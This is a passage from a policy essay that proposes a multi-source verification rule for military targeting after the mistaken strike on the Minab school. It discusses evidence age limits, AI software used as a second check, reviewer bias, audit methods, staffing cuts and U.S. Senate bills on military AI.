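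The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) set a stricter limit in an instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage. Images used to estimate collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can grant a waiver for images up to 180 days old if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. According to a footnote, this limit does not require anyone to update the databases. An analyst could therefore use a recent image to look for civilian buildings around a target but rely on an old database entry to identify the target itself.

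Under the same instruction, staff had to assume that a protected site inside a military base, such as a school, still had its protected function "unless confirmed otherwise", and had to map it as a separate facility. This protected a school only once someone had recognised the building as one. For dual-use objects, the commander decided the main function from "current intelligence", which the instruction did not define. A later version replaced the instruction, but the later version is classified, according to Defense Daily.

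Völkerrechtsblog cites a New York Times report that officers are also expected to consult a second source, NGA data, if the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is old. This expectation did not prevent the strike at Minab.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm policy could have supplied people to do such checks. Its 2022 action plan covered large wars as well as counterterrorism. The Trump administration has since tried to close the centre that trains staff in this work, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Congress would have to change the law first. The staff cuts described earlier did not require a change in the law.

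NATO's published doctrine is more general. *AJP-3.9* requires a legal assessment before any attack and warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to strike. NATO's targeting centre in Britain uses intelligence of all kinds. For no-strike procedures, the doctrine refers staff to the classified American instruction. An earlier edition (NATO 2016) called for "particular care" with targets near sites on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph because the paragraph derived the duty to limit collateral damage from distinction, while American lawyers derive it from proportionality. Neither the requirement for a legal assessment nor the call for care specifies how many sources planners need or how recent the sources must be.

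### A draft rule

The draft below fills those gaps. It borrows from doctrine, legal writers and a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which would require commanders to verify targets with a source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". In the last column, "new" marks wording that has no published source.

| Part | Draft text | Origin |
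|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule covers every building, structure and piece of infrastructure, whatever the database calls it. It does not cover visible military vehicles, ships and weapons, the interception of incoming weapons, or troops defending themselves under fire. | Trigger new; exemptions adapted from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the bill and NATO |
| Sources | Two independent observations must support the military use. At least one must be of a kind that could reveal a mistake. If civilians also use the object, another source must show how they depend on it. | Number new; Voss advises combining different kinds of intelligence |
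| Common origin | Sources that go back to the same observation, informant or database entry count as one. A source of unknown origin does not count. | New; British doctrine already expects staff to record origins |
| Age | Evidence of an object's use may be at most 90 days old, and the last check for civilians at most 48 hours old. Facts that change faster have shorter limits. | 90 days adapted from the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the rest new |
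| Civilian use | Staff must search public maps, listings and recent images for signs of civilian use, and save what they find. | Adapted from proposals by Hathaway and Revkin and by Palantir |
| First judgement | A reviewer must write down what the object is and who uses it before seeing the database label or the software's score. | New |
| Default | If a required source is missing, too old or contradicted, forces do not attack. | Extends the legal presumption of civilian use |
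| Override | A named commander senior to the approving officer may waive a missing source or an age limit for one target, if waiting would allow a specific, imminent harm. Nobody may set aside evidence that the object is purely civilian. | New; adapted from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's conditions for urgent vetting |

A rule that covered only objects already listed as civilian or dual-use would take less work, but it would have missed the Minab school, which the database listed as military. A rule for every target would waste effort on tanks and warships, which analysts can usually identify from one good picture. The draft therefore covers everything fixed to the ground. A barracks with soldiers drilling in the yard needs confirmation too, but staff should be able to provide it quickly. The law of war still applies to every exempt target.

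### How many sources, and from where

Requiring one recent source would catch many outdated labels but would not protect against an informant who lies. Requiring two would protect better but would also reject more valid targets. The draft does not specify which two, so if cloud blocks a satellite image, analysts can use radar or an intercepted call instead.

The wording of the bill in the U.S. Congress shows why whether sources share an origin matters more than whether a person or a machine produced them. People created the old entry for the Minab school, so a commander could have cited it as the non-AI source confirming Maven's recommendation, even though the recommendation only repeated the entry's label.

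In some places a second source may not exist. Suppose an informant reports a rocket workshop in a cellar. Pictures show only a house, and nobody there uses a phone. Analysts can look for indirect evidence, such as lorries arriving at night or someone buying large amounts of fertiliser. If they find none, the draft forbids the attack unless a senior commander overrides it. This is stricter than Article 57, under which one very good source may be enough, and it will sometimes protect a real workshop. That is acceptable when the alternative is to bomb a house on one person's word. But in a region where most targets have only one source, commanders would either stop attacking fixed sites or use the override constantly. They would then need to collect more intelligence there, because the rule protects few people if they waive it for most targets.

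### How old the evidence can be

The right age limit depends on how quickly a kind of object changes. If a share λ of such objects changes use each year, the probability that one has changed within t years of the last observation is

1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λ × t when the result is small

Suppose 4 per cent of buildings in and around military bases change use each year, and a military accepts a 1 per cent chance that its evidence is out of date. The evidence can then be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25 years old, or about three months. After seven years, the chance that a building's use had changed would be 24 per cent. Once fighting starts, families may move into empty buildings much faster. If 1 per cent of buildings changed use each day, the evidence could be at most one day old.

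These rates are invented, but a military could estimate real ones by rephotographing a random sample of sites and counting the changes. Until then, 90 days is a sensible limit because American staff have already worked with it for collateral damage images. The period has to start on the day of the observation, so the military would need to redefine "date of last information".

Retired general David Deptula objects that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be of little use in a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a war could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. The draft exempts many of these targets, such as an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait, but it still covers railways, bridges and power stations.

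Checking 10,000 fixed sites in one day, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, or about 208 analysts on 12-hour shifts. Three analysts could do the same work in peacetime if it were spread over each 90-day period, at about 28 hours of work a day in total. This would leave much less to do on the first day of a war, although some sites would need far longer than 15 minutes and the figures assume that someone has already taken the pictures. NATO wants preparation for targeting to be a priority in peacetime because detailed analysis takes so long.

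The final 48-hour check is harder to prepare. If satellites and drones cannot photograph every site in time, commanders will have to attack some later. A Pentagon official told the magazine that using speed as an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians", which is a reason to accept some delay.

### Searching for civilian use

Because the no-strike list is incomplete, the draft also requires staff to look for evidence against the nomination, such as a playground in an image, a school's website or a clinic on a public map. They should search in the local language as well as English. A search that finds nothing does not count as evidence of military use, because many small schools and clinics have no website.

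Looking up a single building online shortly before an attack could alert the enemy. Staff can avoid this by downloading maps and listings for the whole country in advance and searching the copies. An enemy could also add a false school to a public map, so a listing should prompt a closer look but not settle by itself whether the building is a school.

A more serious objection is that armed groups will store weapons in schools if signs of children prevent attacks. The draft does not make schools immune. If two current and independent sources show rockets in a classroom, the school may have become a military objective, and the commander must then weigh the expected harm to civilians. But confirming this takes time, and fighters who know the rule can exploit it by moving the rockets every few days, which is a real military disadvantage. However, armed groups already have a reason to hide among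 civilians, and a military that stopped checking would also hit schools with no rockets in them.

### Software as the second check

If Albergotti is right that AI would probably have avoided the mistake at Minab, software may be the best second check available. The argument for using it in the search is strong, since few targeting teams can compare thousands of pictures by hand.

Take again the example of 1,000 site records, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose software compares old and new images of every site, and flags 80 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the correct ones:

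- Wrong records flagged: 20 × 80% = 16
- Correct records flagged: 980 × 10% = 98

At 15 minutes each, analysts could study the 114 flagged sites in 28.5 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000, and would find most of the errors. They would miss four wrong records among the 886 sites that the software did not flag.

The draft rule therefore allows software to stop an attack but not to clear one. If the software flags a site, a person takes a closer look. If it finds nothing, a person must still examine the new image, though that site can go to the back of the queue. The image counts as a source, and the software only interprets it. If an attack cannot wait for this review, the commander needs an override.

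The instructions given to the software also matter. If the planners' picture of Minab dated from about 2019, it already showed the fence and the football pitch, so a program that compared it with a picture from 2026 might have found no important change. Someone would also have had to instruct the program to look for signs of a school, or to go back to the 2013 image from before the fence. By Albergotti's account, reviewers normally send a site for computer comparison only after they notice an anomaly, but running the comparison on every site first would help them notice anomalies.

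Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can have terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. The comparison is useful, but a car crash is obvious at once, while a military may never learn that its software approved the wrong building as a target. In the same article, retired general Jack Shanahan warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### A written judgement before the score

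The reviewer should first judge the object from the images and reports alone. The draft rule hides both the software's score and the database label, because the label "naval base" can influence a reviewer as much as a score of 94 per cent. The reviewer writes a few sentences about what the object appears to be, who uses it and what remains uncertain, and then sees the label. If the description and the label disagree, the default applies until someone resolves the difference.

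The evidence for this part is weak, because many participants in the aircraft and drone experiments gave correct answers first and still abandoned them. The main benefit may be the written record. According to Just Security, the military AI bills in the Senate don't specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. This clause covers only independence, so a military would still have to give reviewers enough time.

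Hiding the label removes context that analysts often need to know what to look for, so the reviewer should be free to write "cannot tell". That answer leaves the question to other sources and does not count towards the two sources the rule requires.

Critics may also expect the form to become box-ticking. A tired reviewer could write "military building, no civilians seen" for 50 sites in a row. The form can make this harder by requiring details that a colleague can compare with the image, such as the number of entrances, the kinds of vehicle and what is in the yard. Planting occasional false nominations would catch reviewers who still write the same sentence every time. Some box-ticking will remain, so the draft does not rely on the form alone.

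### Refusal and override

Under current procedure, when an agency doesn't vote, staff must tell the commander that no answer arrived rather than record an abstention. The draft goes further by treating a missing answer as a missing source, which blocks the attack. Without this default, agencies would raise the fewest objections on the busiest days because nobody would have time to write them.

The draft allows an override of the two-source requirement for cases such as a rocket launch from a building that only one camera can see. An absolute ban on attacking without two sources would be clearer, but it could prevent a commander from responding in such cases. The officer who would normally approve the strike cannot authorize the override, since that officer may be under pressure to keep to a schedule.

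The grounds for an override come from the existing rules for urgent vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands that want an answer within 48 hours to link the request to an imminent attack or an unexpected need. The words "operational necessity" are not enough by themselves. Under the draft, the commander must record:

- which check is missing, and what staff did to complete it
- what harm will probably occur if the attack waits, and when
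- why no other target or weapon would prevent that harm
- their name and the time of the decision

Each override covers one target and expires after 24 hours, so a commander cannot waive the rule for a whole list.

The attacker's own timetable is not a valid ground. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military cannot choose a method that leaves too little time for precautions and then use the lack of time as an excuse. A commander who plans to hit 1,000 targets on the first morning has created that shortage. Human Rights Watch also calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards, whereas the draft would let militaries keep using it.

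Some lost targets will matter a great deal. Early in the war in Afghanistan, the general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb, and Deptula says the United States lost a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of the restrictive rules. Nobody can know the answer to the question he asked afterward, "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" The draft would avoid that bottleneck, because the usual officer can approve a strike when the evidence is complete. But a leader who stops for an hour in a house that only one source has identified could still escape.

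Waiting can also turn out to do little harm. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an American F-16 pilot, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when fighters opened fire from buildings in a town. Bombing them would have been lawful, he told the magazine, but he and his wingman held back for fear of killing civilians. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. The delay was easier to accept because the enemy's fire was not hitting much.

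### An electricity substation

Suppose the database lists a substation outside the port town as the power supply for a coastal radar. The entry rests on a two-year-old plan of the grid, which is too old to count. Analysts find a call from last week in which the radar's crew complained that a fault at the substation had cut their power. A satellite image from yesterday shows a line still running from the substation to the radar. The call and the image are both current and have separate origins, and analysts could have caught a mistake from the image if the line had been gone.

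The search for civilian use then finds a notice from the electricity company showing that the substation also supplies the town's hospital and water pumps. An aid organisation reports that the hospital has generator fuel for 12 hours. Engineers estimate that repairs would take five days.

The draft rule now no longer blocks the attack, but the commander knows that patients could lose power for more than four days. The attack may therefore be disproportionate, or the commander may decide to hit the radar or its power line instead. The checks might take two or three days. If the radar were about to guide missiles at a ship, a senior commander could waive a missing source, but would still have to consider the hospital.

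### A bridge under time pressure

A drone crew sees enemy tanks 40 minutes from a bridge. An intercepted message, sent ten minutes ago, contains an order for the tanks to cross it. The video and the message are independent sources and recent enough, so confirming the bridge's military use takes almost no time.

Staff prepared the rest in peacetime. Their file shows that the bridge carries a water main and that the next bridge is six kilometres upstream. An analyst checks that the other bridge is still standing, which takes a few minutes. If it is gone, this one is far more important to civilians. Meanwhile the reviewer watches the live video and writes: "Road bridge. One bus and about 20 people on foot crossing now."

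The commander can wait until the people on the bridge have crossed, with half an hour to spare. The commander can also attack the tanks on the road, since the draft exempts visible military vehicles. Without the intercepted order, a senior commander could approve an override by phone on the ground that the tanks would soon reach friendly troops. The people on the bridge would still count in the proportionality assessment.

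### The Minab school

The draft rule would have applied to the school because it was a building, even though the database listed it as part of a naval base. The database entry, Maven's recommendation and any later review that only reread the entry would together have counted as one source. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, about 28 times the age limit. Either the age limit or the common-origin test would therefore have stopped the strike on 28 February, unless a commander had overridden it.

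Stopping the strike would only have gained time. Staff would then have needed a new picture, and a reviewer who saw the pitch, the playground and the separate entrance but not the label would probably have written "school". The search of public listings should have produced the same answer. With that evidence on file, nobody could have used the override.

The rule would have been weakest before anyone obtained the new picture. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data might have tried to bypass this rule too. The rule would have required them to sign a separate statement for this one building, naming the harm that would follow from leaving it standing another day. It is hard to think what they could have written, but a commander in a hurry might have signed a vague statement, or ordered the strike without one if the software allowed it.

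## Enforcement inside a military

A commander in a hurry can ignore a written rule, just as senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data before the Minab strike. To enforce a verification rule, a military has to build it into its software, test whether reviewers still catch errors, and employ enough people to do the checks. Much of the evidence on how to do this comes from airports, welfare offices and police forces, because militaries publish little about how well their reviews work.

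### Locks and warnings

A lock keeps a nomination from moving to the next stage until someone has attached the required evidence, whereas a user can dismiss a warning with one click. For the fuel depot in the port town, the software would check that the folder holds two observations with different origins, that both are recent enough, and that a named reviewer has written a first judgement. It should repeat the check just before the attack, because evidence that was current at approval may have expired.

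A warning lets the attack go ahead unless somebody stops it, while a lock blocks the attack unless somebody finds the evidence or asks a senior officer for an override.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, operators must run Palantir's collateral concern check, but they control its settings. A unit under pressure could therefore search only the no-strike list, and only within 20 metres of the target. Someone outside the unit should choose the settings. The description comes from Palantir's engineers, and the magazine reports no trial of whether the check reduces mistaken strikes.

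Software can easily check a date or a source's identifier, but judging whether the evidence answers the right question is much harder. An analyst who needs one more source could attach last week's photograph of the depot's storage tanks, which does not show who uses the fuel. A lock that only makes people wait would probably achieve little. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not stop people from missing rare targets.

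Staff can also bypass the software by phoning the coordinates to an aircrew. To prevent this, the attacking unit would have to refuse any planned mission against a building that lacks a release code, which the software issues only for a complete folder. Networks fail in wartime, so the military also needs a paper version with the same requirements.

### Logs of each review

A useful log records what was on the reviewer's screen, which images they opened and for how long, what they first wrote, and what they changed after seeing the database label. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use it to check whether the reviewer saw evidence that might have exposed the error.

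Logs can also help reviewers detect deference to software that isn't visible in the final decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an outside audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The software may usually have been right, or the officers may have stopped thinking for themselves. A record of their judgements before they saw the recommendations would help to distinguish the two. If officers had already reached the same answer as the software in 94 of 100 cases, it changed little, but if they had done so in only 70, it changed about 25 answers.

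A log can show that an image was open for 15 minutes, but not whether the reviewer was paying attention to it. Officers might also alter a log after a bad strike, so the software should immediately send a copy to an office outside the command.

Reviewers may fear that their superiors will use the log to blame them for everything that goes wrong. EDPS recommends that investigators who find a missed alert ask not only why the reviewer missed it, but also why the system produced more alerts than one person could handle. If investigators never ask about the system, reviewers will learn to write notes to protect themselves from blame rather than to help the next reader.

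### Rejection rates, review times and overrides

Commanders need some way to monitor thousands of reviews, and the easiest things to count are rejections, minutes and overrides. All three can mislead.

Suppose 1,000 nominations include 20 wrong ones. One reviewer rejects those 20, while another approves them and rejects 20 valid targets. Both have a rejection rate of 2 per cent. If the command then sets a goal of 5 per cent, reviewers can meet it by rejecting more valid targets, or analysts can add nominations that are sure to be rejected.

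Pressure to keep rejections low is probably more common. In Polish employment offices between 2014 and 2019, advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so because the managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving a window open on their screen, and output targets encourage them to stop checking. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, had performance targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

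Overrides of the verification rule may fall because analysts are finding the missing evidence, or because they are accepting weak evidence to avoid involving a general.

Reviewers can also serve an organisation's goals without being given a numerical target. EDPS summarises experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals. People making hiring and lending decisions tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. Similarly, an officer who knows that the command wants 1,000 targets by morning may hurry without being ordered to.

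These counts are still useful for deciding when to look closer. If a team's average review time drops from 30 minutes to 4, someone should find out why. But the command should not reward or punish reviewers for the numbers themselves.

An auditor can get better information by re-examining a random sample of approved targets with fresh evidence. EDPS points out that sampling usually takes place after decisions have caused harm. Fixed targets, however, can be sampled before the attack. Small samples miss rare errors. If four wrong targets remain among 1,000 approved ones, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 66 per cent chance of finding none (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Choosing more of the sample from old records would improve the odds of finding one.

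### False nominations in the queue

Airports have a more direct way of testing reviewers. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of bombs, guns or knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the screener learns at once whether they caught the false threat. Many countries require airports to use it, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The software also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats. A targeting cell could do the same by inserting nominations it knows are wrong, such as a school labelled as a naval site.

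The inserted cases may also make people better at finding real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the 250 real trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more Ts in the real trials without a rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

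When students had to look for both T and O, their improvement on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. If the same is true of targeting, false nominations with wrong coordinates would help reviewers notice wrong coordinates but not a playground. The test cases should therefore resemble known mistakes, including outdated labels, clinics in converted houses and water plants listed only as weapons stores.

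The effect on a reviewer's expectations could be large. Take 1,000 nominations, of which 20 are wrong, and an analyst who doubts 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 10 per cent of valid ones:

- Without test cases: 16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14% of doubts are justified
- With 80 false nominations added: 80 ÷ (80 + 98) = 45% of doubts are justified

Most of the justified doubts now concern test cases, but the analyst cannot tell which cases are tests. An analyst who raises a doubt is right nearly half the time, so speaking up no longer feels like needless obstruction. This requires 80 extra reviews.

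Test cases that look artificial could distort the measurement. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 airport test images to 83 professional screeners. About one image in six looked artificial, and screeners found threats more easily when the threats lay at an odd angle to the other items. The researchers estimated that without this clue the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. False target folders might be easier to recognise as artificial than X-ray images, since a folder contains far more text and history.

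Individual scores are also unreliable when based on few tests. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors on average will usually catch between 12 and 19 out of 20, so a command should combine several months of results before judging anyone.

The greatest danger is that someone approves a false nomination and a unit attacks it. The review software must remove every test case before it can reach a target list, and must never copy one into the target database, because that would spread the false label to every headquarters. If a military cannot guarantee both, it should run the tests only in exercises. The psychological evidence comes from tasks that take seconds, so it may not apply fully to someone who spends an hour studying a building.

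### A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict

Two people can review a target separately or one after the other. EDPS explains that separate review reduces the influence of the first person's judgement, while sequential review leaves more room for reflection. Separate review suits targeting better, because an officer who sees a colleague's approval may look for reasons to agree with it.

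The experimental evidence on whether a second searcher helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. Two reviewers who read the same outdated folder will also make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should be able to request new images and choose what to examine.

If the two disagree, the nomination should stay blocked until a third person resolves the disagreement with further evidence. Otherwise a commander could choose the more convenient verdict.

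Separate reviews have another benefit, because they help estimate how many errors both people missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 16 wrong nominations, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20

The two reviewers found 19 different errors between them, so about one probably remains. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kind of case, such as schools that are hard to recognise from above.

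A red team goes further than a second reviewer because its job is to challenge a plan. In August 2023, the US Army held the first course at a revived school for red teams, as part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon expected these teams to help the military avoid misidentifying targets. The Army later stopped paying for the instructors, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026).

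### Workload caps and the number of analysts

A workload cap limits how many target nominations one person may review in a shift. Once a reviewer reaches the cap, the software assigns them no more, and the remaining nominations wait. A shortage of reviewers then creates a visible queue, whereas without the cap it might lead to shorter and shorter reviews. Human Rights Watch similarly wants militaries to keep the speed and scale of AI systems within their users' cognitive capacity.

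Airport research supports limits on continuous work. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners' performance at security checkpoints began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Analysing a building is slower and more varied than screening bags, so the ten-minute figure does not apply directly. A cap on the number of reviews can also fail if the reviewer rushes through them and goes home early, or if the command adds untrained people to clear the queue.

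The right cap depends on how long a proper check takes. If confirming a target takes one analyst-hour, the basic calculation for 1,000 targets a day is

1,000 hours ÷ 12 hours per shift = 83.3, or 84 analysts

If breaks and handovers take a quarter of each shift, nine hours remain, and the cap should be nine targets per analyst. The other safeguards add to the total:

| What the military requires | Analyst-hours a day | Analysts needed |
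|---|---|---|
| One review of each target, no breaks | 1,000 | 84 |
| One review, with breaks and handovers | 1,000 | 112 |
| Two separate reviews | 2,000 | 223 |
| Two separate reviews, plus 80 false nominations | 2,160 | 240 |

A military would need even more people in a long war, because analysts need days off. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, reviewing each target once would take 38 analysts, allowing for breaks. For a planned first wave, 20 analysts could complete all 2,160 hours of work in 12 days before the war, leaving only the final checks for the last two days.

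Software could reduce these numbers. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that, during an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce assessments of civilians in an area by 97 per cent. Suppose an analyst spends 40 minutes of the hour gathering information and 20 minutes judging it. If software cuts only the gathering time by 97 per cent, the whole task takes about 21 minutes, and one review of 1,000 targets needs 40 analysts instead of 112. The faster search is useful only if it still finds the school, and The Intercept gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy.

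### Cuts to the civilian-protection offices

While the American military was adopting faster targeting software, it cut most of the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. They worked in the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon set up in 2022. According to ProPublica, they mapped where civilians were before an attack and investigated afterwards what had gone wrong. Some also acted as red teams, challenging proposed strikes.

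The published figures differ in detail but show cuts of a similar scale. The fullest account is Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which relies on internal memos and unnamed officials. The Intercept obtained an unreleased annual report from the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's research and training hub. The Office of Senator Luján (2026) published a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that adds details about special operations forces.

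| Office | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 | The Intercept |
| Central Command | 16, or 10 by another count | 1 | Defense One; The Intercept |
| Joint Special Operations Command | Not given | None; the office closed | Office of Senator Luján |

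The two figures for Central Command may differ because one includes unfilled posts. Many parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring for the programme.

Senior officers had advised against the cuts. In early 2025, about a year before the strike on the Minab school, Hegseth offered commanders a choice between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. According to Defense One, Central Command said it needed at least nine people and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

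DoD OIG found problems with the programme, including slow hiring and a steering committee that did not track progress properly. Even so, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the rest. Work stalled or went backwards after officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026.

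That month the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size. Defense One reported in August that a partial revival could come soon, but no public decision has followed.

These specialists did not review every target, so restoring them would not supply the 84 or more analysts in the calculation above. Staff also need access to operations. A defence official told The Intercept that others had "boxed out" the center when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen in 2025. Another said Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

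### Returning the results to the target database

After a strike, analysts should compare what the weapon hit with what the target folder described. If the folder was wrong, they should correct the database and the no-strike list, and search for other records with the same flaw. After Minab, for example, they could look for every building inside an old base boundary that now has its own entrance. They can also turn the mistake into a test case for reviewers.

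Enforcement requires a shared record of civilian harm. The Defense Department's inspector general reports that the Pentagon was building a data platform for this, but the Army stopped funding it. The platform had passed three of five development stages and was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025. In May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. According to The Intercept, he said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. By then, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents.

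If investigators examine only strikes that lead to complaints, they will miss mistakes in places without witnesses or internet access. They should also assess a random sample of other strikes. If they found no wrong targets among 300 randomly chosen strikes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. They must use evidence from outside the target database, or they will repeat the error that led assessors to dismiss reports of a bombed hospital in Mosul.

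Serious harm could also trigger a pause. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where developers stop releasing new versions once a service has failed too often. Hudson proposes that after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, a targeting system be suspended in comparable missions until independent reviewers have examined the data and the approval process. Commanders who depend on the system would have a reason not to confirm the harm, so credible reports from outside the military would have to be enough to start the pause.

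### Commanders who want speed

The obvious objection, which the Minab reports support, is that a commander who wants speed will override any lock.

A lock still changes what commanders have to do. They can dismiss one warning about a whole list in seconds. If a lock requires a signed reason for each outdated record, a commander with 300 of them has to make 300 decisions and leave evidence of each. Some commanders would sign them all, but others would postpone the doubtful targets because that would be easier than signing.

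Requiring a more senior officer to approve overrides makes them scarcer, because there are fewer senior officers and they have less time. Suppose one general spends ten minutes on each request. Reviewing overrides for 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations would take just over eight hours, but reviewing them for 30 per cent would take 50 hours, and the general would have to delegate, sign without reading or let most of the targets wait. Senior approval therefore works only while most targets have proper evidence. A general is also further from the images and the analysts, and may know less about the building than the officer who requested the override.

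Higher rank does not guarantee more caution. In the dispute over the civilian-protection programme, the commanders wanted to keep more staff than the defence secretary did. Sending every override to the Pentagon's political leaders could therefore have made approval easier. A better rule would require a senior officer who is not responsible for the campaign's schedule to sign each override and send a copy to the inspector general the same day.

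The leadership can also order engineers to switch the lock off. Logging that order outside the command would expose it but not prevent it. An inspector general can document the loss of a safeguard but cannot order the military to restore it. When the Defense Department's inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the Pentagon complied with federal law on civilian casualties, the policy office replied that it saw no need for one.

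## Enforcement by legislatures, courts, suppliers and treaties

Congress can write a verification rule into law and withhold money from a military that ignores it, which an inspector general cannot do. Courts can punish individuals, software companies can set conditions in their contracts, and governments can agree on rules with each other. All of them first have to find out what happened inside a secret process. Many current proposals concern autonomous weapons, and some do not cover decision support systems at all.

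### Six bills in the US Senate

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. The table summarises the comparison that Just Security made of them.

| Bill and sponsors | Human review | Testing | Records and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act (Coons, Reed) | Sorts AI systems by how much human judgement they need to limit risks to life | Throughout a system's life | Monitoring and reporting after deployment |
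| HALO Act (Schiff) | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements; operators assess whether outputs are lawful | In realistic settings with civilians present, including how people and machines work together | Continuous monitoring; a store of incidents and failures |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver | For a waiver, the system may not make more errors than a trained operator | No broad system of oversight |
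| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A person must look again at uncertain or anomalous outputs | Throughout a system's life | Documents and audits for high-consequence uses; notice to Congress, with delays allowed for security |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Commanders or operators must understand the setting in which they use a weapon | Must strengthen human understanding and oversight | The military keeps records of targeting decisions |
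| WARP Act (Kelly, Cotton) | No rule on reviewing targets | Studies when AI improves or weakens human performance | A Pentagon assessment of the effects on personnel |

None of the six in the comparison requires independent sources. The separate Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act mentions sources, but an old database entry typed by a person could satisfy it.

Most of these bills would probably not have exposed the wrong record at Minab. Gillibrand's bill calls for a second look at anomalous outputs, but a recommendation that matches the database does not look anomalous. Under Schiff's bill, an operator would have assessed whether the recommendation was lawful, but might have relied on the same wrong record. Schiff's designated commander and Kelly's targeting records would be more useful afterwards, to investigators establishing who approved the target and why. But Just Security finds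 little guidance in the bills on what the records must contain. Without the origin and date of each source, a record would explain little about why the target was approved.

Slotkin's error test applies only to waivers for autonomous weapons. Congress could adapt it for targeting software, but the test would then also need to require the program to catch a fixed share of outdated records. Suppose a human team and a program each review the same 1,000 nominations, 20 of which rest on outdated records, and both accept all 20. The team makes ten other mistakes and the program makes five. Without the added requirement, the program would pass with an error rate of 2.5 per cent against the team's 3 per cent, even though 20 of its 25 errors come from outdated records that neither it nor the team checked.

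The WARP Act addresses the risk that officers who rely on software will gradually lose the skill to question it. A verification rule depends on that skill, because it cannot work if nobody can recognise, for example, a school in overhead imagery.

### The defence bill for 2027

These proposals are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the act as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year.

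The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The text largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the text, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

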